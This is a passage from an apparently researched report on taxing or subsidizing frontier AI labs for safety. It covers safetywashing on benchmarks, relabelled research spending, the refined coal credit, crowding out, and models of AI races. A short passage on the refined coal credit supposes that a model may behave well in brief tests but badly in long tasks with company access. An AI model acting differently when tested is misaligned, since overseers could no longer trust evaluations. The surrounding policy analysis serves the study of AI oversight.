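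| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5 percent on average. A lab that trained a larger model could therefore expect higher scores on the first four benchmarks without doing any safety work. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety.

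The high correlations for QuALITY and GPQA are based on how well models answer the questions by themselves. An oversight experiment can use the same questions to test whether a weaker judge reaches the right answer with help from a stronger model, so the correlations don't show that research on scalable oversight is worthless. But a tax inspector who saw only that a lab's GPQA score had risen couldn't tell whether the lab had improved its oversight or just its model.

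*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) confirms part of this, using results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to each other, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The pattern was similar for models from before and after October 2024.

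One popular bias test shows how this can happen. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly, so better reasoning raises the score even if the prejudice remains. Desai and colleagues note that this is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model.

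Desai and colleagues grouped safety benchmarks into categories, such as refusing harmful requests, and found that many in the same category ranked the models differently. Wang and colleagues found something similar for AI agents. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked safest of 18 on a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks. But on R-Judge, where models review records of agents' actions, it recognized only 4 percent of the safe records as safe. A lab that could choose the test that determined its subsidy would choose one on which its model already did well.

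Real safety work may still be detectable. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of AI agents' failures, reports that training aimed specifically at safety made agents much less vulnerable than general improvements in capability would predict. A government could subsidize that difference. If models of a certain capability usually scored 80 on a safety test and one lab's model scored 84, the government could pay for the extra 4 points. This would avoid rewarding a lab for simply training a larger model, although the lab could still train its model for that particular test.

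### Relabelled research in China

Ordinary research credits provide evidence of how much relabelling to expect. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies a programme that cut a company's income tax if its research spending reached a set share of its sales. From 2008, a large company that spent at least 3 percent of its sales on research paid tax at 15 percent instead of 25 percent.

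Suppose a company has sales of 300 million yuan, a profit of 30 million and research spending of 8.4 million. It must spend 9 million on research to qualify. If it records 600,000 yuan of office costs as research, it saves 3 million yuan in tax.

Chen and colleagues looked for relabelled spending in companies' tax returns. Unusually many companies reported research spending just above the threshold. At that point, their other administrative expenses dropped sharply, as one would expect if they had moved those expenses into research. Chen and colleagues estimate that 24.2 percent of the reported research was relabelled. This estimate is less certain than the drop in other expenses, because it comes from a model of how companies respond to the programme, not from audits of their accounts.

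The programme had more safeguards than many tax credits. Companies had to apply and undergo a special audit, and the tax agency kept the invoices for their purchases from other companies, which made it hard to claim for something they had never bought. But a company could still put a real purchase in the wrong category, which an auditor may find hard to detect. A lab's invoice for computing time would have the same weakness, because the chips cost the same whether the lab uses them to study deception or to train a better chatbot.

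If companies relabelled spending at the rate found in China, a 25 percent credit for AI safety would cost the government about 33 cents for each dollar of real safety work. That might still be worth paying, since Chen and colleagues find that even with relabelling, the Chinese programme would be worthwhile if other companies benefited modestly from the research. Relabelling could be more common in AI safety, because accountants have decades of experience defining research and hardly any defining AI safety. It could also be less common, because a government could afford to send expert auditors to a handful of frontier labs.

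Chen and colleagues also find that, when relabelling is easy, a threshold can produce more real research for the money than an ordinary credit. Fewer companies apply, so auditors can examine each one more closely. This advantage would probably be small for frontier AI, which has few companies to audit under either system.

### The refined coal credit

The US tax credit for refined coal was supposed to pay for results. Refiners sprayed coal with chemicals meant to reduce pollution when a power plant burned it, and received about $7 for each ton. To qualify, they had to show that the treatment cut nitrogen oxides by 20 percent and either sulfur dioxide or mercury by 40 percent. By 2017 the credit cost about $1 billion a year.

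Refiners usually demonstrated the required reductions in a laboratory. Prest and Krupnick (2019), in *How Clean is “Refined Coal”?*, compared them with the actual reductions at power plants from 2016 to 2018. Their data covered over 90 percent of the coal burned by the US power sector, and they accounted for each plant's pollution controls. Nitrogen oxides and mercury fell by about half the required amounts or less, and sulfur dioxide hardly fell at all. Prest and Krupnick found no evidence that any plant met the targets.

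One likely reason is that a laboratory boiler differs greatly from one in a power plant. A major testing laboratory used a boiler with a capacity of less than 1 megawatt, while the average boiler in the study had a capacity of about 500 megawatts. AI safety tests could fail in the same way, since a model may behave well in a short conversation with a tester but badly in a week-long task with access to a company's computers. A government that paid for test results would need to check them against how the models behaved after release.

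The treatment could also pollute water, which the credit did not take into account. Bromide from the chemicals can escape in a plant's wastewater and help form carcinogens in drinking water. Near one Duke Energy plant, bromide levels fell by 75 percent after the refining stopped. The credit rewarded reductions in three air pollutants, so nobody earned anything by protecting the water, which is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom describe.

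The published version of *How Clean is “Refined Coal”?* (2020) puts the credit's costs at more than seven times its benefits. A rule that Congress applied until 2008 might have prevented some of this. It also required refining to raise the coal's market value by at least 50 percent, so a refiner had to find a power plant that would pay much more for the refined coal. Hardly anyone claimed the credit while that rule applied. A comparable rule for AI would require the lab to pay a substantial part of the cost itself, which would make useless safety work unprofitable. But labs could still relabel product work as safety work, since they already want to pay for it.

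### Who would collect the subsidy

The investors who owned the refineries collected most of the coal credit. They typically bought coal from a power plant, treated it and sold it back at a discount of $0.75 to $2 a ton, so the plant got 11 to 29 percent of the $7-a-ton credit. The investors paid for chemicals and equipment out of the rest, but a refinery cost only $4 million to $6 million to build. The investors included drug companies and large financial firms, and one firm claimed $850 million in credits over a decade.

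If the credit went to AI labs, some of it could end up with their employees. Few people can do advanced safety research, and training more takes years. If every lab used its credit to bid for the same people, salaries would rise, but the amount of research might barely change at first.

Large labs would also have an advantage in deciding what qualified. Narotzki notes that tax authorities may lack the expertise to judge claims about AI and could need outside help. The people who understand frontier models best mostly work for the companies that build them. A leading lab could sincerely recommend its own methods as the standard. Its existing work would then qualify, while a competitor with a different approach would have to start again.

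Even neutral rules can favour large companies if they require a lot of paperwork. Suppose it costs $2 million a year to document safety work and pay for an audit, and the credit is 20 percent. A lab that spends $400 million on safety receives $80 million, so the paperwork is a minor expense. A small company that spends $5 million would receive only $1 million and wouldn't apply. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* makes a similar argument about safety rules that delay cheaper competitors. It lists approved evaluators, law firms and compliance firms among those who gain, and they would presumably also welcome a subsidy with complicated conditions.

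A nonrefundable credit would favor profitable companies, because it reduces the tax a company owes but pays nothing to a company that owes none. Many young AI companies lose money, so they would get nothing immediately. US law lets companies save unused research credits for up to 20 years, but the delay makes the credits less valuable. If a company first makes a taxable profit in seven years and discounts future money at 10 percent a year, a $10 million credit is worth about $5.1 million to it today. A large, profitable technology company could use the same credit at once. Universities and charities that do safety research generally owe no income tax, so the credit would not help them.

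The existing US research credit makes an exception for very small companies, which can use it against their payroll taxes. According to Strike Tax's *AI and the R&D Tax Credit*, the limit is $500,000 a year for a company with less than $5 million in receipts and less than five years of revenue. That could help a start-up that sells testing tools, but it is tiny compared with the cost of research on frontier models.

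A refundable credit, which the government pays in cash to companies that owe no tax, would treat profitable and unprofitable companies alike. But it would also attract people who set up companies just to claim it. Grants avoid much of this problem because officials review each project and choose which ones to fund, but that gives an advantage to applicants with experienced grant writers.

### Exemptions from a tax

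Companies can also capture a tax by arguing for exemptions. A lab that would owe $3.4 billion for a model, as in the earlier example of a one-in-a-million risk, would gain that much from an exemption. The benefit of refusing the exemption is spread over the whole population, so few people would write to a legislator about it. Sweden, for example, introduced a carbon tax in 1991 and two years later cut the rate for manufacturers to a quarter of the general rate.

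AI developers may be able to justify an exemption by pointing to others who would benefit. Legislators might exempt research to protect universities, and a lab could then classify its most powerful internal system as research. They might also exempt models that anyone can download, because small businesses depend on them, even though a developer can't withdraw such a model once people have copied it. Narotzki expects companies to fight Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's penalties similarly, by lobbying against them, arguing for weaker standards and looking for loopholes.

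Rival companies provide some protection against unjustified tax exemptions. A lab that pays the full tax has a strong reason to object if a competitor doesn't, and it knows the industry well enough to explain why the competitor should pay. This protection disappears when all the leading labs want the same exemption, as they probably would for models they use only internally. With a subsidy, a lab has less reason to object to a generous definition of safety research if it can claim the credit too.

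A bad exemption leaves some risk untaxed and loses the government revenue, while under a bad subsidy the government pays for relabelled spending and gets no extra safety. Both are hard to reverse because the companies that benefit will lobby to keep them. The refined coal credit covered only a refinery's first ten years of operation, but in 2018 legislators from coal states introduced bills to give existing refineries ten more.

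## Would public money replace safety spending that firms would have done anyway?

A lab that planned to spend $100 million on safety research could claim a subsidy for all of it without changing its plans. An expert auditor would approve the claim because the work would be real, but the public would get no extra safety. Additionality is the share of subsidized safety work that a lab would not have done without the subsidy, and here it is zero. Crowding out is the fall in private safety spending caused by public spending on the same work. In this case, each dollar of subsidy replaces a dollar of the lab's own money.

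Public money can also crowd out safety work indirectly. It can raise the pay of scarce researchers, so that the same safety budget funds less work, or make people at a lab feel that safety is no longer their responsibility. A tax doesn't pay for work that a lab had already planned, but it could also raise researchers' pay or weaken their sense of duty.

### Paying for planned work

Suppose a 25 percent credit on all safety spending leads the lab to spend $110 million instead of $100 million. The government pays $27.5 million for $10 million of additional work, or $2.75 per added dollar. Only about 9 percent of the subsidized spending is additional. The lab itself pays $82.5 million, which is $17.5 million less than it would have spent without the credit, and it can use the savings to build stronger models.

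The government could instead pay the credit only on spending above a fixed baseline of $100 million. An extra dollar of safety work would still cost the lab 75 cents, so the lab would have the same incentive to spend more. If it again spent $110 million, the government would pay $2.5 million, or 25 cents per added dollar.

The credit works only if its baseline is close to what the lab would have spent anyway. A lab that planned to double its safety budget to $200 million would collect $25 million without changing its plans. A lab that planned to cut its budget to $60 million would have to spend another $40 million before it received any money, so it would probably ignore the credit.

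Frontier labs grow so fast that a fixed baseline for safety spending would soon be out of date. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026), more than three times its revenue for all of 2025. A safety budget that grew in line with revenue would be far above its 2025 level.

Labs also change their safety spending for reasons unrelated to subsidies. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some frontier training and said that its new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its use of compute. Nobody subsidized that monitoring, but if a credit for spending above the previous year's level had existed, the government would have paid a quarter of the cost, and the monitoring would have looked like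 evidence that the credit worked.

Grants to outside researchers can crowd out a lab's own safety work, even though the lab receives none of the money. If a grant-funded university team publishes a good method for detecting deceptive models, a lab may cancel its own $20 million project to invent one. The grant may still be worthwhile, because every lab can use the published method, whereas the lab might have kept its own secret.

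### A baseline that moves

The tax credit that ARI proposed to Congress in 2025 includes a rule against paying for research that developers already fund. A developer could claim 25 percent of its spending on qualifying research, but only if it spent more than in the previous year. It would also have to publish its findings, with redactions where security required them, and maintain a publicly available policy on managing the risks of more capable models. The credit would end after ten years, which would give companies time to plan and Congress a chance to review it.

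The proposal doesn't specify whether a developer that meets the spending rule gets the credit on all its safety spending or only on the increase, and both versions have serious flaws.

Suppose the credit applies only to the increase in safety spending over the previous year. An extra dollar this year earns the lab 25 cents, but it also raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which reduces next year's credit by 25 cents. At an interest rate of 10 percent, that loss is worth 22.7 cents today. The lab's net gain is therefore about 2.3 cents, and a $10 million project would earn it about $230,000 instead of $2.5 million.

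A lab could collect more credit by varying its spending from year to year. A lab that spends $100 million every year never gets any credit, but one that alternates between $50 million and $150 million, perhaps by paying for two years' computing time at once, spends the same on average and collects $25 million every second year. Labs would also have a reason to delay projects until the credit's tenth and last year, when each added dollar earns the full 25 cents because there is no later credit to lose.

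The credit can be expensive even if it gives labs little incentive to spend more on safety. If a lab already planned to double its safety budget every year, half of each year's spending would count as an increase, and the government would pay for an eighth of the total.

In the other version, any increase in spending unlocks the credit on all spending. An example in Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, an explanation of the proposal published by ARI, fits this version. It applies the 25 percent rate to all $40 million that an imaginary developer called Matrix spends on qualifying research. A lab that spent $100 million last year would then get nothing if it spent $100 million again, but $25 million if it spent one dollar more.

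This rule would be quite good at preventing cuts. A lab that wanted to reduce its budget to $80 million could instead spend an extra $20 million to keep it just above $100 million, and receive $25 million. But the rule would discourage one-off projects. A lab that spent an additional $20 million on a special project this year would earn another $5 million in credit, but next year it would have to spend more than $120 million to get any credit. If it returned to its usual budget of slightly over $100 million, it would lose about $25 million in credit. Labs could also easily meet the condition by relabelling a small amount of ordinary spending as safety spending.

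Haykel's example treats the resulting $10 million as income on which Matrix pays no tax. At the US federal corporate rate of 21 percent, exempting $10 million saves the company $2.1 million, or about 5 percent of what it spent on the research. An ordinary 25 percent credit would take the full $10 million off its tax bill. Haykel offers the exemption as only one possible design, but Congress's choice of design would matter a great deal to a company.

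A better baseline would grow with the lab without depending much on its past safety spending. For example, the government could pay 25 percent of the cost of safety compute above 6 percent of the lab's total research compute. An extra dollar of safety compute would then raise the baseline by only 6 cents, so the lab would receive 23.5 cents in credit. An extra dollar of other research compute would reduce the credit by 1.5 cents, acting as a small charge on building stronger models.

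The disadvantage of a single threshold is that labs already devote different shares of their research compute to safety. A lab already above the threshold at 10 percent would be paid for work it was doing anyway, while one at 2 percent would gain nothing by going to 4 percent if that was still below the threshold. Setting a separate threshold for each lab would help, but it would reward labs that had neglected safety before the law passed.

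ARI's publication rule might be worth something even if labs would have done most of the subsidized research anyway, because the credit could pay for access to results they would otherwise have kept secret. But 25 percent of the research cost is an arbitrary amount to pay for publication.

### What ordinary research credits achieved

No country has tried a large tax credit for AI safety research, so the best evidence comes from credits for research in general. Economists have learned a lot from a UK reform that gave some companies a more generous credit than others of similar size.

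From August 2008, the UK doubled the size limits for its more generous research tax credit, which served small and medium-sized companies, raising the limit on assets from €43 million to €86 million. Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2022), in *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?*, compared companies whose 2007 assets were just below the new limit with those just above it. The two groups had been similar beforehand, and no other government programme used the same limit, so a difference that appeared afterwards was probably due to the credit.

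Companies just below the limit increased their research spending by about £63,000 a year more than those just above it. That is large compared with the average before the reform, about £74,000, which was low because most of the companies did no research. Companies below the limit also applied for more patents, an increase of about three-quarters of the earlier average. Relabeling office costs as research doesn't produce patents, so this is good evidence that much of the extra research was real.

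Other studies used different comparisons. Guceri and Liu (2019), in *Effectiveness of Fiscal Incentives for R&D*, used tax filings to compare medium-sized companies, which gained from the 2008 reform, with large ones. Scott and Glinert (2020), in *Evaluation of the Research and Development Expenditure Credit (RDEC)*, assessed a later UK credit for the tax authority that runs it. These are the estimates of how much extra research each pound of public money produced:

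| Study | Companies | Extra research per £1 of public money |
|---|---|---|
| Dechezleprêtre and colleagues | Small and medium-sized, profitable | £3.90 |
| Dechezleprêtre and colleagues | Small and medium-sized, loss-making | £2.90 |
| Dechezleprêtre and colleagues | Large | £1.90 |
| Guceri and Liu | Medium-sized, compared with large | about £1 |
| Scott and Glinert | Users of the later credit | £2.40 to £2.70 |

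The figure of £1.90 for large companies is less certain than it looks, because Dechezleprêtre and colleagues assumed how large companies responded instead of measuring it. They chose a response at the bottom of the range that their data on smaller companies allowed.

In a separate study of the UK scheme for large companies, Guceri found that they increased their research spending by around 18 percent on average. This implies that a 1 percent fall in the cost of research raises spending by about 1.35 percent. Guceri used data from the national statistics office instead of tax claims, so companies had less to gain by exaggerating their spending.

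If an AI lab responded as strongly, a 25 percent credit on all safety spending would raise its budget from $100 million to about $147 million. Each added dollar would cost the government 78 cents, instead of $2.75 in the example where the lab adds only $10 million. That example is therefore pessimistic compared with the evidence on ordinary research. According to Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, most other studies find that a 1 percent fall in cost raises research spending by 1 to 2 percent, and their own estimate is about 4 percent.

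Some studies of grants use a similar method, comparing applicants that officials ranked just high enough to get money with those ranked just too low. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite work by Howell and others on US grants to small businesses, which found that winners had more patents, raised more venture capital and were more likely to survive. Studies in northern Italy also found that grants increased investment and patents, especially at smaller companies.

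Officials who choose grants can still pick projects that companies would have paid for themselves. A manager whose programme needs successes has a reason to choose commercially promising work, which is also the work most likely to go ahead without help. Wallsten, in *The R&D Boondoggle*, argues that governments should reward managers for avoiding such projects, but that this would be difficult. The manager would need to know what each company would have done without the grant.

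### Why AI labs might respond less

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found a clear increase in patents from the UK credit only in industries where companies hold little cash compared with their capital. They warn against applying their results to companies of every size. A small firm may have a good project that no bank will finance, and a credit can make it possible.

Frontier labs are not short of cash in that way. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing for a stock market listing, puts Anthropic's cash on hand at $131 billion, more than 1,000 times the total assets of a company near the UK limit. If Anthropic declines to run a $50 million safety project, lack of money is unlikely to be the reason.

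Labs may be short of chips, in which case a credit for safety research covers only part of the revenue they lose by not using those chips to serve customers. Suppose an hour on a chip costs a lab $2 but could earn it $4 from customers. If the lab uses the hour for safety research instead, a 25 percent credit pays it 50 cents, which is only 12.5 percent of the revenue it gives up.

The credit could have a larger effect over several years, because a lab can lease more chips in that time. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing lists $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. A credit that Congress promised for ten years might affect how much of that capacity the company set aside for safety, even if it changed little in the first year.

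Researchers also cannot repeat the UK studies for frontier AI. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues had 5,744 companies near the limit, so one company's unusual decision hardly affected the result. Frontier AI has only a handful of labs, so a new chief executive or a serious accident at one of them could easily hide the effect of a credit.

### What labs and governments spend on safety

Anthropic has published some of the information a government would need. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed that the public track how labs divide their compute. The company estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research compute from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

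This gives a rough upper limit on spending for safety compute. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If all of it had gone to research and that week in July was typical, safety compute would have cost about $540 million. The real amount must be considerably lower, because the company also uses its chips to serve customers. However, the estimate excludes safety researchers' salaries.

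A 25 percent credit on all of Anthropic's safety compute would cost the government at most about $134 million for half a year. That would be a large sum for most research programmes but only about 0.8 percent of the company's revenue in the same period.

OpenAI's 20 percent measures how much extra compute the new monitoring needs, while Anthropic's 6 percent measures how much research compute goes to safety, so the two figures aren't comparable. A lab could use 20 percent more compute to monitor its agents and still do very little research on making them safer.

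Outsiders have tried to estimate the balance from job titles and publications. Olson (2026) suggests in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Job titles can mislead, though, since an engineer who builds monitoring software may not be called a safety researcher. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* instead measures the share of published research, but describes its link to the labs' real priorities as dubious. A company that publishes its safety research and keeps its capability research secret would look much more careful than it is.

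Public grants are small by comparison. The UK's AI Security Institute launched an international research fund, the Alignment Project, in 2025 with about £15 million, some of it from companies and charities. Even if a fund of this size displaced private spending pound for pound, it would make little difference to a large lab's budget.

Better disclosure would let outsiders compare labs and notice when one cut its safety budget. It would not show how much safety spending a subsidy had added, because no company's accounts show what it would have spent without one. A lab's internal plans might, but once a credit existed, the lab would have a reason to set its planned spending low.

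### Competing for the same researchers

A safety subsidy could set off bidding for scarce researchers. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found that this happens in ordinary research. Most research spending goes to salaries, and the number of scientists grows slowly, so a good part of any new public money goes into higher pay. US government research spending raised pay most noticeably for scientists in defence-related fields, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers.

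Suppose labs employ 100 experts on deceptive AI at $1 million each. A subsidy raises the labs' combined budget for these experts from $100 million to $110 million, but nobody can train another expert within a year. If the labs compete for the existing 100, pay rises to $1.1 million and the amount of research stays the same. A university group with $10 million can then hire only nine experts instead of ten.

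Goolsbee regards this loss at unsubsidized employers as direct crowding out. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* quotes one of his examples, in which computer makers without federal funding had to pay their electrical engineers more because the government was funding research elsewhere.

Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of how well research policy works may be 30 to 50 percent too high because of higher pay. A policy that appeared to buy an extra $1 of research would then have bought only 67 to 77 cents' worth. The UK estimates of extra spending could have the same error, but higher pay alone can't explain why companies also applied for more patents.

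Higher pay for existing researchers may absorb less of a subsidy in AI safety than it did in defence research. Many people who build stronger models could learn to do safety work, so higher pay could attract them fairly quickly. Capability research might then slow a little, which most supporters of a safety subsidy would welcome. AI systems also do a growing share of research, and accounted for about 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July 2026. The more safety research AI can do reliably, the more of a subsidy would go to computing time instead of higher pay for the same experts.

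A tax on risk would also push up safety researchers' pay, because every lab would want more of them to reduce its tax bill. The labs would pay for the raises themselves, but the university group would still lose an expert.

### Paying instead of feeling responsible

People sometimes behave better when nobody puts a price on what they do. Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) tested this in *A Fine is a Price* at 11 private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. When parents arrived after the four o'clock closing time, a teacher had to stay with their children.

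For four weeks, Gneezy and Rustichini simply counted late arrivals. Then seven centres, chosen at random, began to charge 10 shekels per child (about $2.70) for a delay of ten minutes or more. The other four charged nothing. Twelve weeks later, the seven centres dropped the fine without explanation. These are the average numbers of late arrivals per centre each week:

| Period | Seven centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
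|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 7.8 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 14.9 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 16.8 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals roughly doubled under the fine and didn't fall when it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine changed how parents understood their arrangement with the centre. Parents might previously have felt guilty about imposing on a teacher or worried about what would happen after several delays, but the fine made arriving late look like a service they could buy at a low price.

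Something similar could happen at an AI lab. A researcher who wants to delay a release can argue that the company has a duty not to endanger people. Once the company pays a tax on risk, a manager can reply that it has already paid for the danger. A subsidy could lead the same manager to treat safety work as something the government buys, and to end it when the payments stop. The day-care result is a reason to worry about ARI's ten-year limit, although Gneezy and Rustichini followed the parents for only four weeks after the fine ended.

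The study is weak evidence about companies, because they already make most decisions by comparing costs and profits. If a lab already ignores its duty to the public, a fine or subsidy can't weaken its sense of duty. The evidence on subsidies is weaker still, because the study tested a fine, and Gneezy and Rustichini describe earlier research on rewards as even less conclusive than research on punishments.

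The size of the charge also matters. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would probably have stopped parents from coming late. More lateness isn't necessarily bad, though, if the fine covers the cost of looking after the children. A babysitter in Haifa earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the fine would have paid for at least half an hour of care, and parents very rarely arrived more than half an hour late. If the centres had given the money to the teachers who stayed, everyone might have been satisfied.

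A Pigouvian tax is also meant to work as a price, so if it equals the full harm, it matters little whether it weakens anyone's sense of duty. But if a legislature sets the tax at 1 percent of the harm, only the lab's sense of duty protects the public from the other 99 percent, and a manager who believes the company has paid its share may stop acting on it.

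## Do the answers change when developers are racing?

A lab may skip a safety test because the test is expensive, or because a rival could use the extra weeks to release first. A tax on risk makes skipping the test more expensive and a subsidy makes running it cheaper, but neither stops the rival from releasing first. Several models of such races, built by economists and computer scientists, together suggest that racing only slightly weakens a tax equal to the full harm, but considerably weakens the low taxes and modest subsidies that a legislature might pass.

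### Punishing unsafe developers or rewarding safe ones

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares punishment and reward in a race between two developers. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at normal speed, while an unsafe one skips them and moves faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings.

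Suppose the prize is worth 100 over the time a safe developer needs to win it. An unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast but has a 50 percent chance of disaster. If both developers are safe, each can expect 50. An unsafe developer racing a safe one always finishes first and averages 75 over the same time, even after accounting for disasters. If both are unsafe, each averages only 37.5. Each developer therefore gains by being unsafe, even though both would do better if both were safe.

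At that speed, the conflict arises when the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, developers tend to be careful without outside pressure. Below 33 percent, they gain more from the extra speed than they lose from disasters.

In the range of risk where developers need an incentive to be careful, punishment usually works better than reward. It can help even if the punisher loses as much speed as the unsafe rival. Reward does better only when a developer gives up a lot of speed to add much more to a safe competitor's, for example giving up 1.5 units to add 3. But strong punishment also makes developers careful when the risk is below 33 percent. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, and they recommend rewards when nobody knows how large the risk is, because rewards don't have this side effect.

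That advice doesn't apply well to catastrophic risk, because a disaster in the model hurts only the developer that caused it. At a 20 percent chance of disaster, two unsafe developers together average 120, compared with 100 for two safe ones, so carelessness is the better outcome in the model. If each disaster also harmed the public by as much as the prize is worth, the public would lose 30 on average, and the total for two unsafe developers would fall to 90, making safety the better outcome.

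*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, describes these punishments and rewards as government taxes and subsidies. In the model, however, competing developers provide them, for example by reporting a rival's misconduct or sharing staff with a safe rival. A government wouldn't fall behind in a race by collecting a tax, so it would mostly avoid the drawbacks that limit punishment in the model.

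### When more expensive compute makes AI safer

Jensen and colleagues study changing the price of compute, a policy that a government could carry out more easily. In their model, each lab buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a lab's chance of winning, while more safety lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt every lab.

A lab's performance is p = B × X_p^β, where X_p is the compute it spends on performance. The odds that it avoids a disaster are s = A × X_s^α ÷ p^θ, where X_s is the compute it spends on safety. A and B measure how productive the lab is at safety and performance, and the exponents α and β measure how quickly extra compute improves each. The exponent θ measures how much harder a better-performing system is to make safe.

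Putting the first equation into the second gives s = (A ÷ B^θ) × X_s^α × X_p^(−θβ). If a lab multiplies both kinds of compute by c, its odds of safety change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). When θ is greater than α/β, the exponent is negative, so a lab that increases both kinds of compute in the same proportion becomes more dangerous.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that α/β is 1. If θ is 1.5, doubling both inputs multiplies the odds of safety by about 0.84. A lab's chance of avoiding disaster would fall from 90 percent (odds of 9 to 1) to about 88 percent. If θ is 0.5, doubling both inputs multiplies the odds by about 1.19, and the same lab's chance would rise from 90 percent to about 91 percent.

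A higher price makes labs buy less compute for both purposes, so it raises safety if θ is greater than α/β and lowers it if θ is smaller. Real labs might not cut both uses by the same proportion, but identical labs always followed this rule when Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for many combinations of parameter values. They describe this as a robust observation, not a mathematical proof.

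A flat tax on compute could therefore make AI more dangerous, and a general compute subsidy could make it safer, depending on θ, which nobody has measured for frontier AI. One reason to suspect that θ is high for the worst risks is that people find it harder to check the work of a system more capable than they are. But if future AI systems do most of the safety research, extra compute could start to increase safety faster than it increases danger.

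Subsidizing only safety compute avoids part of this problem because it makes safety cheaper relative to performance. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, quevivasbien's summary of the paper, posted on Jensen's website, concludes that changing compute prices alone doesn't look especially promising. It suggests that taxes or discounts tied to what a lab does, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, would probably work much better.

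### Subsidizing one lab

A government might prefer to help the lab it trusts most. In the model, a large enough subsidy to any single lab brings the chance of disaster close to zero, because the lab gets so far ahead that no competitor can threaten its lead and it can use the subsidized compute for safety. This result depends on the prize for winning having a fixed size, since a lab that could always earn more from a better system would keep spending on performance even without a serious competitor.

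Smaller subsidies can backfire, even when they go to the more careful lab. Suppose one lab expects to lose twice as much from a disaster as its rival does. If the government halves the careful lab's compute price, that lab spends more on safety, but the rival falls behind and cuts its safety spending to catch up. The rival's cuts may outweigh the careful lab's increase. If the rival gets the subsidy instead, it is under less pressure and can spend more on safety, while the careful lab won't sacrifice much safety to keep up. In one of the paper's examples, subsidizing the rival is safer at every value of θ.

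quevivasbien's *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors* reaches the same conclusion for taxes. If the government must charge one lab more for compute, it often does better to charge the careful one, which can be trusted not to save money on safety. The post gives a good reason for caution, though. Every lab in the model can cause a disaster and none ever quits. If only the leading lab were dangerous, a rival that fell too far behind might give up instead of taking more risks.

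Subsidizing the careful lab is better if only the winner can cause a disaster and the other lab thinks safety takes almost no effort. When the two labs' beliefs are closer, it can be better or worse. Helping the more productive lab is often better than helping a weaker one, because an even contest encourages both to cut corners on safety. But if safety gets much harder as performance improves, a moderate subsidy to any lab does more harm than no subsidy.

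These results concern subsidies for compute that a lab can use as it likes. They are a strong reason not to give a lab cheap chips because of its reputation for caution, but a weaker reason not to pay it for a particular safety test.

### Racing at an expected loss

A race can continue even when every lab expects to lose by it. Suppose ten equal labs compete for a prize worth $60 billion, and there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster that would cost each of them $50 billion. A lab that stays in the race has an 8 percent chance of winning the prize without a disaster, which is worth $4.8 billion on average. It also expects to lose $10 billion from the disaster, for a net loss of $5.2 billion. But if leaving wouldn't change the risk, a lab that left would still expect to lose the $10 billion and would have no chance at the prize, so it stays.

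*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. The firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. The paper finds that they expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though they expect to end up worse off.

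Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the same point. In a market with few firms, more resources can lower the risk, because firms that value the outcome put some of the extra money into safety. In a crowded market, more resources raise the risk. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda as saying that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources". A government could instead limit the number of competitors and support those that remain.

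This makes a subsidy that attracts new labs look worse. In the earlier example of the smoky factories, new firms added to the harm by producing more. In a race, each new lab can also make the existing ones less careful. The same effect makes a tax with a large fixed cost look a little better, since fewer labs would enter. But nobody has calculated the critical number for the real industry, so a government wouldn't know whether its country was above or below it.

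### How racing changes the right tax

The lab that stays in a losing race ignores the $10 billion it expects to lose in a disaster, because it would expect to lose the same amount if it left. Tan models this with two players who can each release a powerful AI system, where a failure would hurt both equally. Each player compares releasing first with letting the other release first. The expected harm from a disaster is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice.

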